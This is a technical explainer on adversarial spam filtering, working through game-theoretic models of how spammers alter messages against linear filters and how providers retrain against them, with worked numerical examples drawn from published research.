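The counterexample needs at least three classes, but a spam filter has only two. Its logistic loss on a spam message rises whenever the score falls, so if each message has its own fixed editing limit, an attacker who maximises the loss will find a version that gets through whenever one exists. The objection still applies to spam when edits are penalised or many messages share a template, because the attacker may then put effort into spam that the filter already delivers. With two classes, the margin on a spam message is −z, so an attacker who maximises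 it has the same aim as Brückner and Scheffer's spammer with a linear loss.

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under one strong attack, a network trained in the standard way classified 44.4% of the altered images correctly at its best point in training and 42.6% at the end. A network trained with their method, using the same number of attack steps, scored 44.3% and 44.1%. The method nearly eliminated the decline in later training but did not raise the best result. Each step also took more computation because the method ran a separate attack for every wrong class.

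Researchers disagree about whether surrogate losses can work in the zero-sum version, even for linear classifiers. Robey and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues (2020) and Meunier and colleagues (2022) claimed that no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear models under attack. A calibrated loss is, roughly, one whose minimum also gives the fewest errors. The logistic and hinge losses are convex, so the claim would cover the usual spam filters. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) challenged it. The theory of the non-zero-sum alternative is also incomplete. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for that alternative, but leaves open whether the new attack method converges and how much data the training needs.

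There is a partial answer for two classes. According to Robey and colleagues, Mianjy and Arora (2024) proved that training converges when the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy loss, and found that training this way made classifiers more robust. Reflecting log(1 + e^−z) through the origin gives −log(1 + e^z). An attacker who maximises this is minimising log(1 + e^z), which is also the loss of a spammer who only wants his mail delivered.

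## How does the spammer respond under each standard loss function?

A spammer whose loss is simply the score lowers that score by ||w||²/ρ, as he did with "free money" above. Other losses lead him to edit more, less or not at all. Suppose that he knows the filter's weights w and intercept b, and has a spam message x with score z. He sends the version x' that minimises

ℓ(z') + (ρ/2)||x' − x||²

Here z' = w·x' + b is the score of the altered message, and ℓ is now the spammer's loss, which rises with the score when he wants his mail delivered.

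### The direction and the size of the change

Many different edits would lower the score by a given amount d. Any part of an edit at right angles to w leaves the score where it was and still costs something, so the cheapest edit runs straight along the weight vector. Its squared distance is d²/s, where s stands for ||w||². The spammer's problem has thousands of features, but it comes down to choosing one number, z', to minimise

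ℓ(z') + ρ(z − z')²/(2s)

He should keep lowering the score until the next small reduction would cost as much as it saves. The saving per unit is the slope of his loss, ℓ'(z'), and the cost per unit is ρ(z − z')/s. Setting the two equal gives his best response:

z' = z − ℓ'(z')s/ρ

x' = x − (ℓ'(z')/ρ)w

Brückner and Scheffer derive the same response, weighted by each message's importance, for any smooth, convex loss. A loss is convex if its slope never falls as the score rises.

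The same formula appears in research on strategic classification, which studies people who alter their data to get a better decision. In the credit-scoring simulation of *Performative Prediction* (2020), loan applicants with a linear loss subtract ε times the weights from their features, where ε corresponds to 1/ρ. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), people want a high score, so they add the weights divided by 2c to their features, where c corresponds to ρ/2.

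The loan applicants can change how many credit lines they have but not their age. If a spam filter also uses features that the spammer can't change, s should include only the weights of the features he can change, because he can't exploit the weights of the others.

The fall in the score depends on the squared weights, so the spammer makes larger changes when the weights are large. In the earlier example, with s = 8.5 and a price of 4, he lowered the score of "free money" from 2.5 to 0.38, a fall of 85%. If we halve all the weights and the intercept, the filter makes the same decisions on unaltered mail, since every score keeps its sign. But s drops to a quarter of its value, and the spammer lowers the score only from 1.25 to 0.72, a fall of 43%. So by shrinking the weights, the regulariser also makes the filter harder to evade in this model.

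### Five losses applied to one message

The table gives the spammer's response under five losses for a message with a score of 1, a filter with s = 1 and an editing price of 1.5. The last column gives the highest original score he would lower to zero, where the filter delivers the message.

| Spammer's loss | Formula | New score z' | Cost of the edits | Highest score he brings to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
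| Linear | z' | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^z') | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Squared | ½(z' + 1)² | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + z') | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Zero-one | 1 if blocked, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.15 |

Only the spammer who counts errors gets this message delivered. The other four pay for edits and the filter still blocks it.

Under **linear loss**, the slope is always 1, so z' = z − s/ρ. Every spam message's score drops by the same 0.67, even if the message would have got through anyway. This makes some sense for a spammer who faces many filters with different thresholds, because a lower score always improves his chances against some filter.

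**Logistic.** Here the slope is 1/(1 + e^−z'), which gives

z' = z − (s/ρ)/(1 + e^−z')

The unknown z' appears on both sides, so we have to solve this numerically. If we start with a guess of 1, the right-hand side gives 0.51. Putting that back in gives 0.58, and the value then settles at 0.57. There is only one solution, because the left side rises with z' while the right side falls. This spammer lowers the score of blatant spam almost as much as the linear one does, reducing a score of 3 by 0.61, but he lowers a score of −2 by only 0.07.

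**Squared.** This spammer wants a score of exactly −1, and his response is

z' = (ρz − s)/(ρ + s)

The spammer closes a fixed share of the gap, s/(ρ + s), which is 40% in this example. This matches a formula that *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes from earlier work by Bishop and colleagues, if we set the spammer's target in that formula to −1 and the penalty for editing to ρ. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still builds on that formula.

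With the squared loss, the spammer's response can be computed without iteration, but the behavior it implies is odd. He works hardest on his most blatant messages, lowering a score of 3 to 1.4, which is still too high to get through. He also works to raise a score of −2 to −1.6, which brings that message closer to being blocked.

The **hinge loss** has slope 1 for scores above −1 and slope zero below. The spammer therefore takes the same step as under the linear loss but stops at −1, and he doesn't waste work on messages that already score less. The sudden change of slope at −1 causes difficulty for methods that need smooth losses, and Brückner and colleagues instead use the trigonometric loss, which is a smooth loss similar to the hinge.

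Under **zero-one loss**, the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the loss jumps, so the slope formula doesn't help. The one-number version of the problem still works. Altering the spam to reach the threshold carries a penalty of ρz²/(2s), and delivery lowers the spammer's loss by 1, so he alters it if the penalty is below 1 and otherwise sends the original. Here the penalty is 0.75, so he alters the spam.

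The advice about small weights fails against this last spammer. If the provider halves its weights and intercept, z² and s both fall to a quarter of their previous values, so ρz²/(2s) stays the same. He cares about the message's distance from the filter's boundary, z/||w||, which rescaling doesn't change. Only a change in the relative sizes of the weights and the intercept can make his task harder.

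The order of the new scores in the table doesn't rank the losses, because a loss of 1 means something different in each row. Multiplying a loss by 2 has the same effect as halving the editing penalty. Doubling the logistic loss, for example, would make its slope at the threshold equal to that of the linear loss, and the new score would be 0.25 instead of 0.57. Rescaling doesn't change the pattern of the spammer's effort. Depending on the loss, the spammer edits every message equally, edits blatant spam the most, or edits only messages within reach of the threshold.

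### Do people stop exactly at the threshold?

Counting errors looks like the most realistic of the five losses, because a message either arrives or doesn't. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) uses the same kind of response for people who want to score above a threshold. Those already above it or too far below it do nothing, and the rest move exactly to it.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object that this behaviour would be visible in the scores, which would pile up at the threshold and leave an empty range on the side that people had moved from. In the worked example, no altered spam would score between 0 and 1.15.

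They find no such trace in several sets of published data. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 was smooth around 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Yelp restaurant ratings showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star, although restaurants gain from fake reviews. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks when teachers could adjust their own students' grades, but the jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

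None of this evidence comes from email, and the exam scores show that the model can be right when people know the threshold and control the score exactly. In those respects, a spammer who tests messages on his own account is somewhere between the teachers and the restaurants. Jagadeesan and her co-authors propose that each person responds perfectly to slightly wrong weights, with random errors that differ from person to person. This spreads out the altered scores and removes the pile at the threshold.

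A smooth loss also removes the pile, but it implies some implausible spending. Jagadeesan and colleagues think a realistic model should not let anyone spend more on changes than a favourable decision is worth. The linear-loss spammer breaks this rule if delivering "free money" is worth 1 to him, because he spends 1.06 and ends with a score of 0.38, which the filter blocks. The smooth losses are better seen as approximations that make the filter's problem solvable than as accounts of what a spammer wants.

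### What the filter loses on the altered spam

The filter's loss need not have the same shape as the spammer's. Ideally it would count errors too, but *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) observes that researchers usually choose the hinge loss to keep training tractable. For a spam message with altered score z', the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z') and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^−z'), as before. The squared loss, another common choice, is ½(z' − 1)².

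For legitimate mail, z replaces −z' in the hinge and logistic formulas, and the squared loss measures the distance from −1 instead of 1.

During training, each spam message pulls the weights towards giving it a higher score. The strength of the pull is the rate at which the filter's loss falls as the message's score rises. The table treats the altered message as fixed.

| Altered score z' | Pull under hinge | Pull under logistic | Pull under squared |
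|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | −1 |

A message at the threshold has twice as much influence on the filter's weights under the hinge or squared loss as under the logistic loss. Under the hinge loss, that influence stays at full strength up to a score of 1 and then drops to zero. Under the logistic loss, it decreases gradually but never reaches zero. Under the squared loss, it is greatest for spam that the filter misses by a wide margin, so a few extreme messages can dominate the weights.

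The spammer's edits change which messages affect training. With the linear response from the worked example, spam that originally scored between 1 and 1.67 ends up below 1. Under the hinge loss, these messages have no effect on ordinary training because the filter already classifies them correctly by a wide enough margin, but after the edits they count at full weight.

A wrong guess about the spammer's loss also does less harm when the filter uses the hinge loss. In the worked example, all five responses leave the message with a score below 1, so its pull on the filter is 1 whichever loss the spammer has. The pull would range from 0.36 to 0.50 if the filter used the logistic loss, and from 0.43 to 1 if it used the squared loss. The direction of the pull still depends on the words in the altered message, so a wrong guess does some harm even with the hinge loss.

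The squared loss also behaves oddly for the filter. It penalises spam for scoring above 1, which is why the last entry in the table is negative. If the linear-loss spammer lowers a message's score from 3 to 2.33, the filter's squared loss falls from 2 to 0.89. Both players' losses fall, even though the filter still blocks the message.

### Why it is harder to maximise the filter's loss

The hostile spammer maximises the filter's loss on the altered message, minus the cost of his edits:

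filter's loss at z' − ρ(z − z')²/(2s)

The smallest edit for a given change in score still runs along the weight vector, since that argument didn't depend on the loss. The harder question is how far to go. If the spammer minimises a convex loss plus a squared distance, the sum is bowl-shaped, and its single lowest point is where the slope is zero. A hostile spammer instead tries to maximise the filter's convex loss, so in his minimisation the loss term curves the opposite way from the squared distance. As Brückner and Scheffer note, the filter's loss and its negative can't both be convex unless the loss is linear.

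The hostile spammer has a single best response if the editing penalty curves more sharply than the filter's loss. In terms of z', the penalty has a curvature of ρ/s and the squared loss has a curvature of 1, so under the squared loss ρ must be greater than s. If ρ is smaller, each further edit gains him more than the penalty it adds, so he never stops editing and has no best response. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most ¼, so any ρ above s/4 is enough. For the filter with s = 8.5, the threshold is 8.5 under the squared loss and 2.13 under the logistic loss.

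Under the hinge loss, the hostile spammer's response has a jump however heavily edits are penalized, because the loss has a corner. With s = 1 and ρ = 1.5 again, suppose a spam message scores a little over 1. A tiny edit brings him a penalty but leaves the filter's loss at zero, so staying put looks right to anyone who checks only small changes. A larger edit can take the score far enough below 1 to leave him better off. From a score of 1.2, he gains 0.13 overall by moving to 0.53. He lowers scores just below 1.33 by 0.67 and leaves scores just above it unchanged.

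With a linear filter, a computer can still find the spammer's best move for each message by searching along a single line. It is harder for the provider to choose weights that anticipate this response. Brückner and Scheffer's method replaces the spammer's decision with the condition that the slope is zero, but for a hostile spammer that condition can also hold at a point that isn't his best move, as it does for staying at 1.2.

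The spammer's best responses can also tie. At exactly 1.33, the hostile spammer is indifferent between staying, which gives the filter a loss of 0, and moving, which gives it a loss of 0.33. Benfield and colleagues assume that a spammer with several equally good responses picks the one that is worst for the filter. Ties can't occur when the spammer has a convex loss and a squared penalty on edits, because each message's features then have only one best version.

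The same limit appears in work on more complex classifiers. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) trains against an attacker who maximises the loss minus a distance penalty, and guarantees performance when the penalty is large enough. In a test with a more powerful attacker on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker's problem was no longer single-peaked for over 10% of the data, so the guarantee no longer applied and the method became a heuristic.

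### A check against attacks with a fixed budget

Replacing the editing penalty with a fixed limit removes most of these difficulties, because the hostile spammer then simply goes as far as he can. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, give exact worst-case changes for this setting. If the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the original may not exceed ε, the worst change to a spam message under either the logistic or the hinge loss is

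x' = x − εw/||w||

which lowers the score by ε||w||. This is the same direction as in the formula for the penalised spammer, who in effect chooses his own limit of ℓ'(z')||w||/ρ. The linear-loss spammer in the worked example moves a distance of 0.67. A hostile spammer with a budget of 0.67 would make the identical edit and also end at 0.33.

Their result for regression confirms that the squared loss behaves oddly. With a target of 1 for spam, the change that is worst for the filter lowers a score below 1 but raises a score above 1. At exactly 1, raising and lowering the score are equally bad for the filter. A hostile spammer whose edits are penalized at a rate above s would not change a message that scores exactly 1, because the first small change gains him almost nothing.

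Maurya and colleagues also allow other measures of distance, which change the direction in which the spammer alters the message. If the limit applies to each word separately, the spammer changes every word with a non-zero weight by the full amount, however small the weight. If the limit applies to the sum of the changes over all words, he changes only the word with the largest weight. In the example filter that word is "free", so he would leave "money" and "meeting" alone.

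## What weights result when filter and spammer take turns?

A provider that receives altered spam can retrain on it, and the new weights give the spammer a reason to alter his mail again. If the weights stop changing, each player is giving a best response to the other. Whether they stop depends largely on how much the edits reduce the spammer's gain.

### One weight and two messages

Suppose that messages have a single feature x, which measures how much sales talk they contain. There is one spam message, at x = 2, and one legitimate message, at x = 0. The filter takes the smallest weight w that gives the spam a score of at least 1 and the legitimate message a score of at most −1, so that both have a hinge loss of zero. The spammer has a linear loss and an editing price of ρ = 4, so he moves his message to

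x' = 2 − w/4

The legitimate message scores b, so the filter sets b = −1. The spam then needs wx' − 1 to be at least 1, and the smallest weight that achieves this is

w = 2/x'

The game starts with a filter trained on the unaltered spam.

| Round | Filter's weight w | Spammer's reply x' | Score of the altered spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 1.143 | 1.714 | 0.959 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.708 | 0.993 |
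| 4 | 1.171 | 1.707 | 0.999 |
| Settled | 1.172 | 1.707 | 1.000 |

The final weight solves w(2 − w/4) = 2, which gives w = 4 − 2√2, or about 1.172. Each round closes about five sixths of the remaining gap between the current weight and this value.

The filter blocks the spam in every round. Its weight still grows, because it is trained to give the spam a score of at least 1 and the spammer keeps pulling the score below that. The filter also becomes stricter, as its blocking threshold moves from x = 1 to x = 0.85, closer to the legitimate message.

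Neither player gains from the exchange. The spam scores 1 at the end, as it did before the spammer edited it, but his edits now incur a penalty of 0.17. The provider's weight is larger, which increases its regularisation penalty. Neither can return to the starting point alone, since the original message would score 1.34 under the new weight.

The equation has another solution, w = 4 + 2√2, or about 6.83, with the altered spam at x' = 0.29. Players who start at this weight stay there. If they start at any smaller weight, the rounds lead to 1.172, and if they start at any larger one, the spammer ends up moving the spam past the legitimate message. Ordinary training starts at 1, so in this example it leads to 1.172.

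### When edits are cheap

At an editing price of 1, the spammer first replies by moving to x' = 1, where his message scores zero and the filter delivers it. The provider retrains and doubles its weight to 2. The spammer then moves to x' = 0, where the legitimate message is, and no weight can separate the two.

For a general price ρ, the weights can settle only if w(2 − w/ρ) = 2 has a solution, which requires ρ to be at least 2. When ρ is 2, the weights rise slowly through 1, 1.33, 1.5 and 1.6 towards 2. When ρ is below 2, this filter and this spammer have no pair of moves at which both would stay.

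A filter that tolerates some errors can still choose a weight after the two messages become identical. If it minimises the hinge loss plus a regulariser with r below ½, it sets the weight to zero, because the feature no longer distinguishes the messages. The spammer then has no reason to edit and goes back to x = 2, and the provider returns to a weight of 1. The weights cycle through 1, 2 and 0 for as long as the two sides keep playing.

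### A reply to the cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues studied the same kind of exchange with real messages and whole words. Their filter starts as naive Bayes, which weights each word by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word ten times as common in spam has a weight of 2.3, and the reverse ratio gives −2.3.

The provider gains 1 for every message it classifies correctly and loses 1 for every spam message it delivers. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for every legitimate message it blocks. The larger this penalty, the higher the odds of spam must be before the filter blocks a message. With a penalty of 10, the odds must exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, they must exceed 500 to 1. The spammer gains 20 from each delivered message, as before, minus the cost of his edits.

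He moves first, against the naive Bayes filter, and gives each blocked message its cheapest successful disguise if that costs less than 20.

The provider can work out these disguises too. When a message x' arrives, the provider calculates how likely a spammer would be to send exactly that message. This is the total probability of all the spam messages he would turn into x', plus the probability of x' itself if he would leave it unchanged. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same.

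In an invented example, spam and legitimate mail are equally common. One blatant advertisement makes up 10% of spam, and the easiest way to disguise it is to turn it into a message that makes up 0.1% of the original spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail. Naive Bayes calculates odds of 0.1 to 0.5 that the disguised message is spam, and delivers it. The adjusted filter adds the 10% of spam that will now arrive in this form, so the odds become 10.1 to 0.5, or about 20 to 1, and it blocks the message. It also delivers the undisguised advertisement, because its model assumes that the spammer would never send it.

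The adjusted filter is no longer linear, because its decision on a message x' depends on which other messages the spammer would turn into x', and no list of word weights can express that. Adding up every possible original would take too long, so the researchers used a lower bound that counts only originals differing from x' in one feature, and found that it worked well.

They tested the reply on the linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. Each cell gives the amount of spam delivered, then the number of legitimate messages blocked.

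| Spammer's edits | Naive Bayes, penalty 10 | Adjusted filter, penalty 10 | Naive Bayes, penalty 1,000 | Adjusted filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94, 2 | – | 165, 1 | – |
| Adds words, paying per word | 481, 2 | 93, 0 | 481, 1 | 164, 0 |
| Adds words, paying per character | 477, 2 | 94, 0 | 477, 1 | 165, 0 |
| Swaps synonyms | 408, 2 | 164, 1 | 414, 1 | 229, 0 |

When the spammer could only add words, the adjusted filter caught about as much spam as naive Bayes did before any editing. It did less well when the spammer could replace words with synonyms. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer rarely sends blatant spam unaltered, so a legitimate message that looks like blatant spam becomes less suspicious.

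These results depend on the spammer making exactly the predicted edits. The model assumes he believes the filter is plain naive Bayes. If he learned of the adjustment, he could send the blatant advertisement undisguised, and in the invented example the filter would deliver it. Real spammers don't follow an algorithm that the provider also runs, so the table better indicates the value of a correct prediction than the results to expect on real mail.

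### Good words that go bad and recover

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more than one round. After each round the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and planned his next disguise against that model. This was a simplification, but the model performed about as well as the actual filter.

When the spammer could only add words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the provider's average payoff alternated between two values. The spammer pads his messages with the words most typical of legitimate mail. These words then become common in spam, so the next filter stops treating them as a sign of legitimate mail and the spammer drops them. They are then found mostly in legitimate mail again, so the filter after that gives them strongly negative weights and the spammer starts adding them again.

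The example with cheap edits showed the same pattern. Each player responds correctly to the other's last move, but that move is out of date by the time the response takes effect. The adjusted filter still did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round, so a provider can benefit from thinking one move ahead even when the game has no equilibrium.

Dalvi and his co-authors played rounds because solving for an equilibrium directly was impractical. Ten yes-or-no word features give 1,024 possible messages, and since a filter may block or deliver each one, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible filters. They state that an equilibrium always exists if each change from one message to another either subtracts one unit from the spammer's payoff or is impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every message, which neither player knows.

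### A spammer who expects the filter to retrain

In the games so far, the spammer responds to the current filter without considering that his edits will change the next one. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, criticise Dalvi and his co-authors for basing the spammer's strategy on the initial filter. Their own model is a Stackelberg game led by the spammer, who chooses how to alter his spam knowing that the provider will see the result and retrain.

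The outcome of the one-weight example changes if the spammer anticipates the filter's response. Unless he makes his message identical to the legitimate one, the filter will choose a weight that gives it a score of exactly 1, so editing costs him money without lowering his final score. At a price of 4, he does best to leave the message at x = 2, and the filter keeps its original weight of 1. His total cost is 1, compared with 1.17 when he reacts to each new filter in turn.

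Kantarcıoğlu and his co-authors model each class of mail as a probability distribution and let the spammer choose from a set of transformations of the spam. A delivered message earns him a fixed profit minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change, but never less than zero. The provider tries to minimize the total cost of misclassified mail, so each side again has its own payoff.

To value a transformation, the method first finds the best filter against it. It then draws a sample of altered spam, counts the profit from each message this filter would deliver and zero for each one it would block, and averages the results. This is Monte Carlo integration, which uses an average over random samples to estimate an integral that is too hard to calculate.

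The spammer's best transformation is the one with the highest average profit. The method looks for it by simulated annealing, a random search that starts from one transformation and repeatedly tries others close to it. The search always accepts an improvement. It sometimes accepts a worse transformation, which helps it escape local peaks, but it becomes less likely to do so as it goes on. With a suitable schedule for reducing that likelihood, the search should come close to the best transformation, but it is slow because it has to find a new filter for every candidate.

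Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues examined the effect of the editing penalty in a simulation with one feature, which let them search a fine grid. Legitimate items averaged 5 on this feature and made up 65% of the total. The spammer's items averaged 1, and he could multiply all their values by a number he chose. Each delivered item earned him 1, minus the penalty rate times the distance he had moved it.

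Before the spammer changed anything, the best filter misclassified only 0.22% of all items. When changes carried no penalty, he got a significant share of his items past even the filter trained to stop them. As the penalty rate rose from 0 to 0.7, he changed his items less and less, and the error fell towards 0.22%. His profit was already close to zero at a rate of 0.2. At that rate, the penalty for moving an item by 4, the average distance between the two classes, is 80% of what the item would earn.

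Raising the penalty beyond a certain point therefore gives the provider little further benefit. The researchers suggest choosing features by how well they work at equilibrium, since a feature that separates the classes perfectly today is of little use if the spammer can easily change it. This fits the earlier finding that filters should rely less on words that are easy to swap, though the evidence here comes from simulated data and a case study of online loans, not email.

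Several transformations may earn the spammer the same maximum profit but cause the filter different error rates. Kantarcıoğlu and his co-authors recommend that the provider then plan for the average or the worst of those error rates.

### One objective for both players

Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla also made the spammer the leader, in papers from 2009 and 2010. Their 2010 model uses convex loss functions and a single shift α for all the spam, and gives both players the same objective. In the notation used so far, it is

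max over α, min over w:  L(w, α) + (r/2)||w||² − (ρ/2)||α||²

where L is the filter's average loss after the shift. The spammer wants the whole expression to be large and the filter wants it to be small, which makes the game zero-sum.

Their algorithm takes turns:

1. Train the filter on unaltered mail. Set α to zero and the spammer's payoff to zero.
2. Keep the weights fixed and find the shift α that is best for the spammer.
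3. Keep the shift fixed and retrain the filter on the shifted mail.
4. If the spammer's payoff has risen, return to step 2. If not, stop.

In a run on synthetic data, this took eight iterations, and the spammer's payoff rose from 0 to 0.2696. The initial weights printed for this run do not separate the two classes, although they should come from training on unaltered data. They may be a misprint, and they make the run hard to retrace from the published numbers. Liu and Chawla also report that the final filter resisted later manipulation better than ordinary filters did, on both real and synthetic data.

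The formula and the algorithm may not solve the same problem. The formula describes a spammer who foresees the filter's reply, while in step 2 of the algorithm he takes the current weights as given. If the rounds converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, which is what Liu and Chawla call their solution. If the objective is convex in w (bowl-shaped) and concave in α (dome-shaped), it doesn't matter who moves first, and the two problems have the same solution.

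### Is the spammer's problem really a dome?

With a convex loss and the regulariser, the filter's problem is convex and has a single minimum. The spammer's problem is not concave in general, although Liu and Chawla claim it is. Because their spammer is hostile, his problem is concave only if the editing penalty curves more sharply than the filter's loss, as was the case when he edited each message separately.

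For the logistic loss, a ρ above ||w||²/4 is enough to guarantee concavity. Liu and Chawla's settings correspond to ρ = 1, so they guarantee concavity only when ||w|| is below 2. Useful filters can easily exceed that. For example, the weights of 2, 1.5 and −1.5 for "free", "money" and "meeting" have a length of 2.92.

A spammer facing that filter has a single message, which mentions "free" once and "money" twice. If the filter counts repeated words, the message scores 4. A method that raises the spammer's objective in small steps lowers the score to 3.82 and stops, because a slightly larger edit would reduce his objective, which is then 0.02. If he lowered the score to −4.40, his objective would be 0.26. The method misses this, so the provider trains its filter against a spammer who barely edits his mail.

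The regulariser reduces the risk by keeping the weights small, and a provider could check ||w|| after each round. A value above the limit doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, since the condition covers the worst case. But the claim isn't enough for a general guarantee.

Taking turns may never settle, even when the objective is convex in the filter's weights and concave in the spammer's shifts. In the toy objective wα + (r/2)w² − (ρ/2)α², with one weight w and one shift α, the spammer's best response is α = w/ρ and the filter's is w = −α/r, so each full round multiplies the weight by −1/(rρ). If r and ρ are both 2, the weight shrinks to a quarter of its size each round and settles at zero, the only equilibrium. If both are 0.5, the weight goes from 1 to −4 to 16 and never settles, although the equilibrium still exists. Heavier penalties on both sides make the steps smaller, so taking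 turns works best when neither side gains much by responding to the other.

### Retraining that keeps the old disguises

The cycles above arise partly because each new filter is trained only on the latest disguise. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes a procedure that accumulates training data instead. It trains a filter, works out how the spammer would alter each spam message in response, and adds the altered copies to the data, labelled as spam. It keeps the originals and all earlier copies, and adds no copies of legitimate mail. It repeats these steps until the data already contain all the spammer's best responses.

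If the number of possible messages is finite, the procedure must stop because it eventually runs out of new copies. In the experiments it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. If features can take any value, the copies may keep changing by tiny amounts, as in the one-weight example with a price of 4. The provider can then stop when the weights hardly move. Keeping the old copies doesn't affect the weights in that example, since the newest copy is always closest to the legitimate message.

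When the procedure stops, the provider's loss after the spammer responds can't be greater than the training loss the provider has already measured. By then the training data include every altered message that the spammer would send against the final filter. The training loss is the sum of the filter's loss on those messages, on legitimate mail, and on the originals and older copies, plus the regulariser, and none of these terms can be negative.

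This guarantee applies to the training mail and requires an exact model of the spammer's best response. It also requires the provider to add copies without removing any. Li and colleagues note that it no longer holds if the provider removes or reweights the copies to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail.

That balance can matter, as the cheap-edits example shows. The data end up with spam at 2, 1 and 0 and one legitimate message at 0. The filter that minimises the hinge loss plus a light regulariser now has a weight of zero and an intercept of 1, so it blocks everything. The spammer goes back to x = 2, which is already in the data, so the procedure stops. The final filter has a loss of 2, all from the legitimate message. The first filter, with a weight of 1, would have had a loss of only 1 after the spammer's reply, plus a regulariser of less than 0.25. Retraining has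 therefore made the provider worse off, even though the bound is correct here.

In experiments on the Enron email with 30 yes-or-no features, the retrained filter did nearly as well as an earlier method by Li and Vorobeychik that directly minimises the loss against the spammer's response. That method could handle only about 10 to 30 features, while retraining was much faster and worked with 2,000. With 2,000 features, the accuracy of ordinary linear filters fell sharply when the simulated spammer could edit messages with little penalty, but the accuracy of the retrained filters hardly changed. Their precision, the share of blocked messages that really were spam, also stayed high, so they were not simply blocking everything.

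The simulated spammer is probably more capable than a human one. Li and his co-authors also used a model of human behaviour, based on an experiment in which volunteers tried to get ten spam and phishing messages past a filter. The volunteers were much less successful than the simulated spammer. Retraining against this model still made the filter significantly harder to evade, which suggests that the procedure can help even if the opponent isn't perfectly rational.

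### Would a spammer show his hand?

Brückner and Scheffer object to models in which the spammer leads, such as those of Kantarcıoğlu and of Liu and Chawla. In these models, the spammer must disclose how future spam will differ from past spam before the provider commits to a filter. They think this contradicts the idea of learning against an adversary, since the provider only has to train on altered data it can already see.

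Kantarcıoğlu and his co-authors had defended this order of play by pointing to what providers do. A provider chooses its features and type of filter before the game begins, and adjusts the weights after it notices a significant change in the mail. Rebuilding the whole system would cost much more. Hotmail's daily stream of newly labelled messages fits this description. The provider sees a spammer's plan when he carries it out, because it receives a copy of everything he sends.

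But the spammer discloses his change too late for the provider to retrain before the first batch. In the one-weight example, when the penalty for editing was small, the first altered message scored zero and got through, and later copies would have too until the provider retrained. Spammers at Hotmail adapted to some new techniques within a week, so they may do much of their business before filters are retrained. In a model where the spammer leads, he earns nothing from this period, because his payoff depends only on the filter that the provider trains in response.

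Brückner and colleagues propose a different model for providers that can add every altered message to their training data and update the filter. It treats each round as a separate play of the same game, in which both players move at once. The provider learns from all earlier rounds but must choose its weights for each new round before the spam arrives.

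## What weights are optimal when both sides move at once?

If the provider and the spammer move at the same time, the provider can't train on the spammer's latest disguise, because he hasn't sent it yet. It has to predict the disguise, knowing that the spammer is also trying to predict the filter. Brückner and colleagues call this a Nash prediction game and give conditions under which it has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The filter's weights in that equilibrium are optimal when both sides move at once.

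### Two costs and four assumptions

The provider gives each of the n old messages an importance factor cᵢ, and the sender gives it a factor dᵢ. Each player's factors add up to 1. The costs are

filter: Σ cᵢ ℓ(w·x'ᵢ, yᵢ) + (r/2)||w||²

sender: Σ dᵢ ℓ(w·x'ᵢ, −1) + (ρ/2n) Σ ||x'ᵢ − xᵢ||²

As before, the sender represents all senders together. The label in his loss is always −1, so he wants a low score for every message, spam or not. The score has no separate intercept, so the regulariser covers all of the filter's parameters.

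If every factor is 1/n, both players use average losses instead of totals. The meaning of ρ does not change, but r = 1 now has the effect that r = n had in the earlier formula.

Brückner and colleagues consider it rational to play the equilibrium only if the players move at the same time, know each other's costs and options, and minimise their own costs, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. The first three conditions depend on the people involved, but a provider can check whether there is exactly one equilibrium from the loss functions, the importance factors and the two penalties.

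### Two equilibria that don't mix

The example with one weight and two messages shows why the fourth assumption matters. At an editing price of 4, it has the two equilibria found earlier, shown in the top left and bottom right cells of the table. Each cell gives the spam's score and, in brackets, the spammer's total cost.

| | Spam at 1.707 | Spam at 0.293 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1.172 | 1.00 (1.17) | −0.66 (5.17) |
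| Weight 6.83 | 10.66 (10.83) | 1.00 (6.83) |

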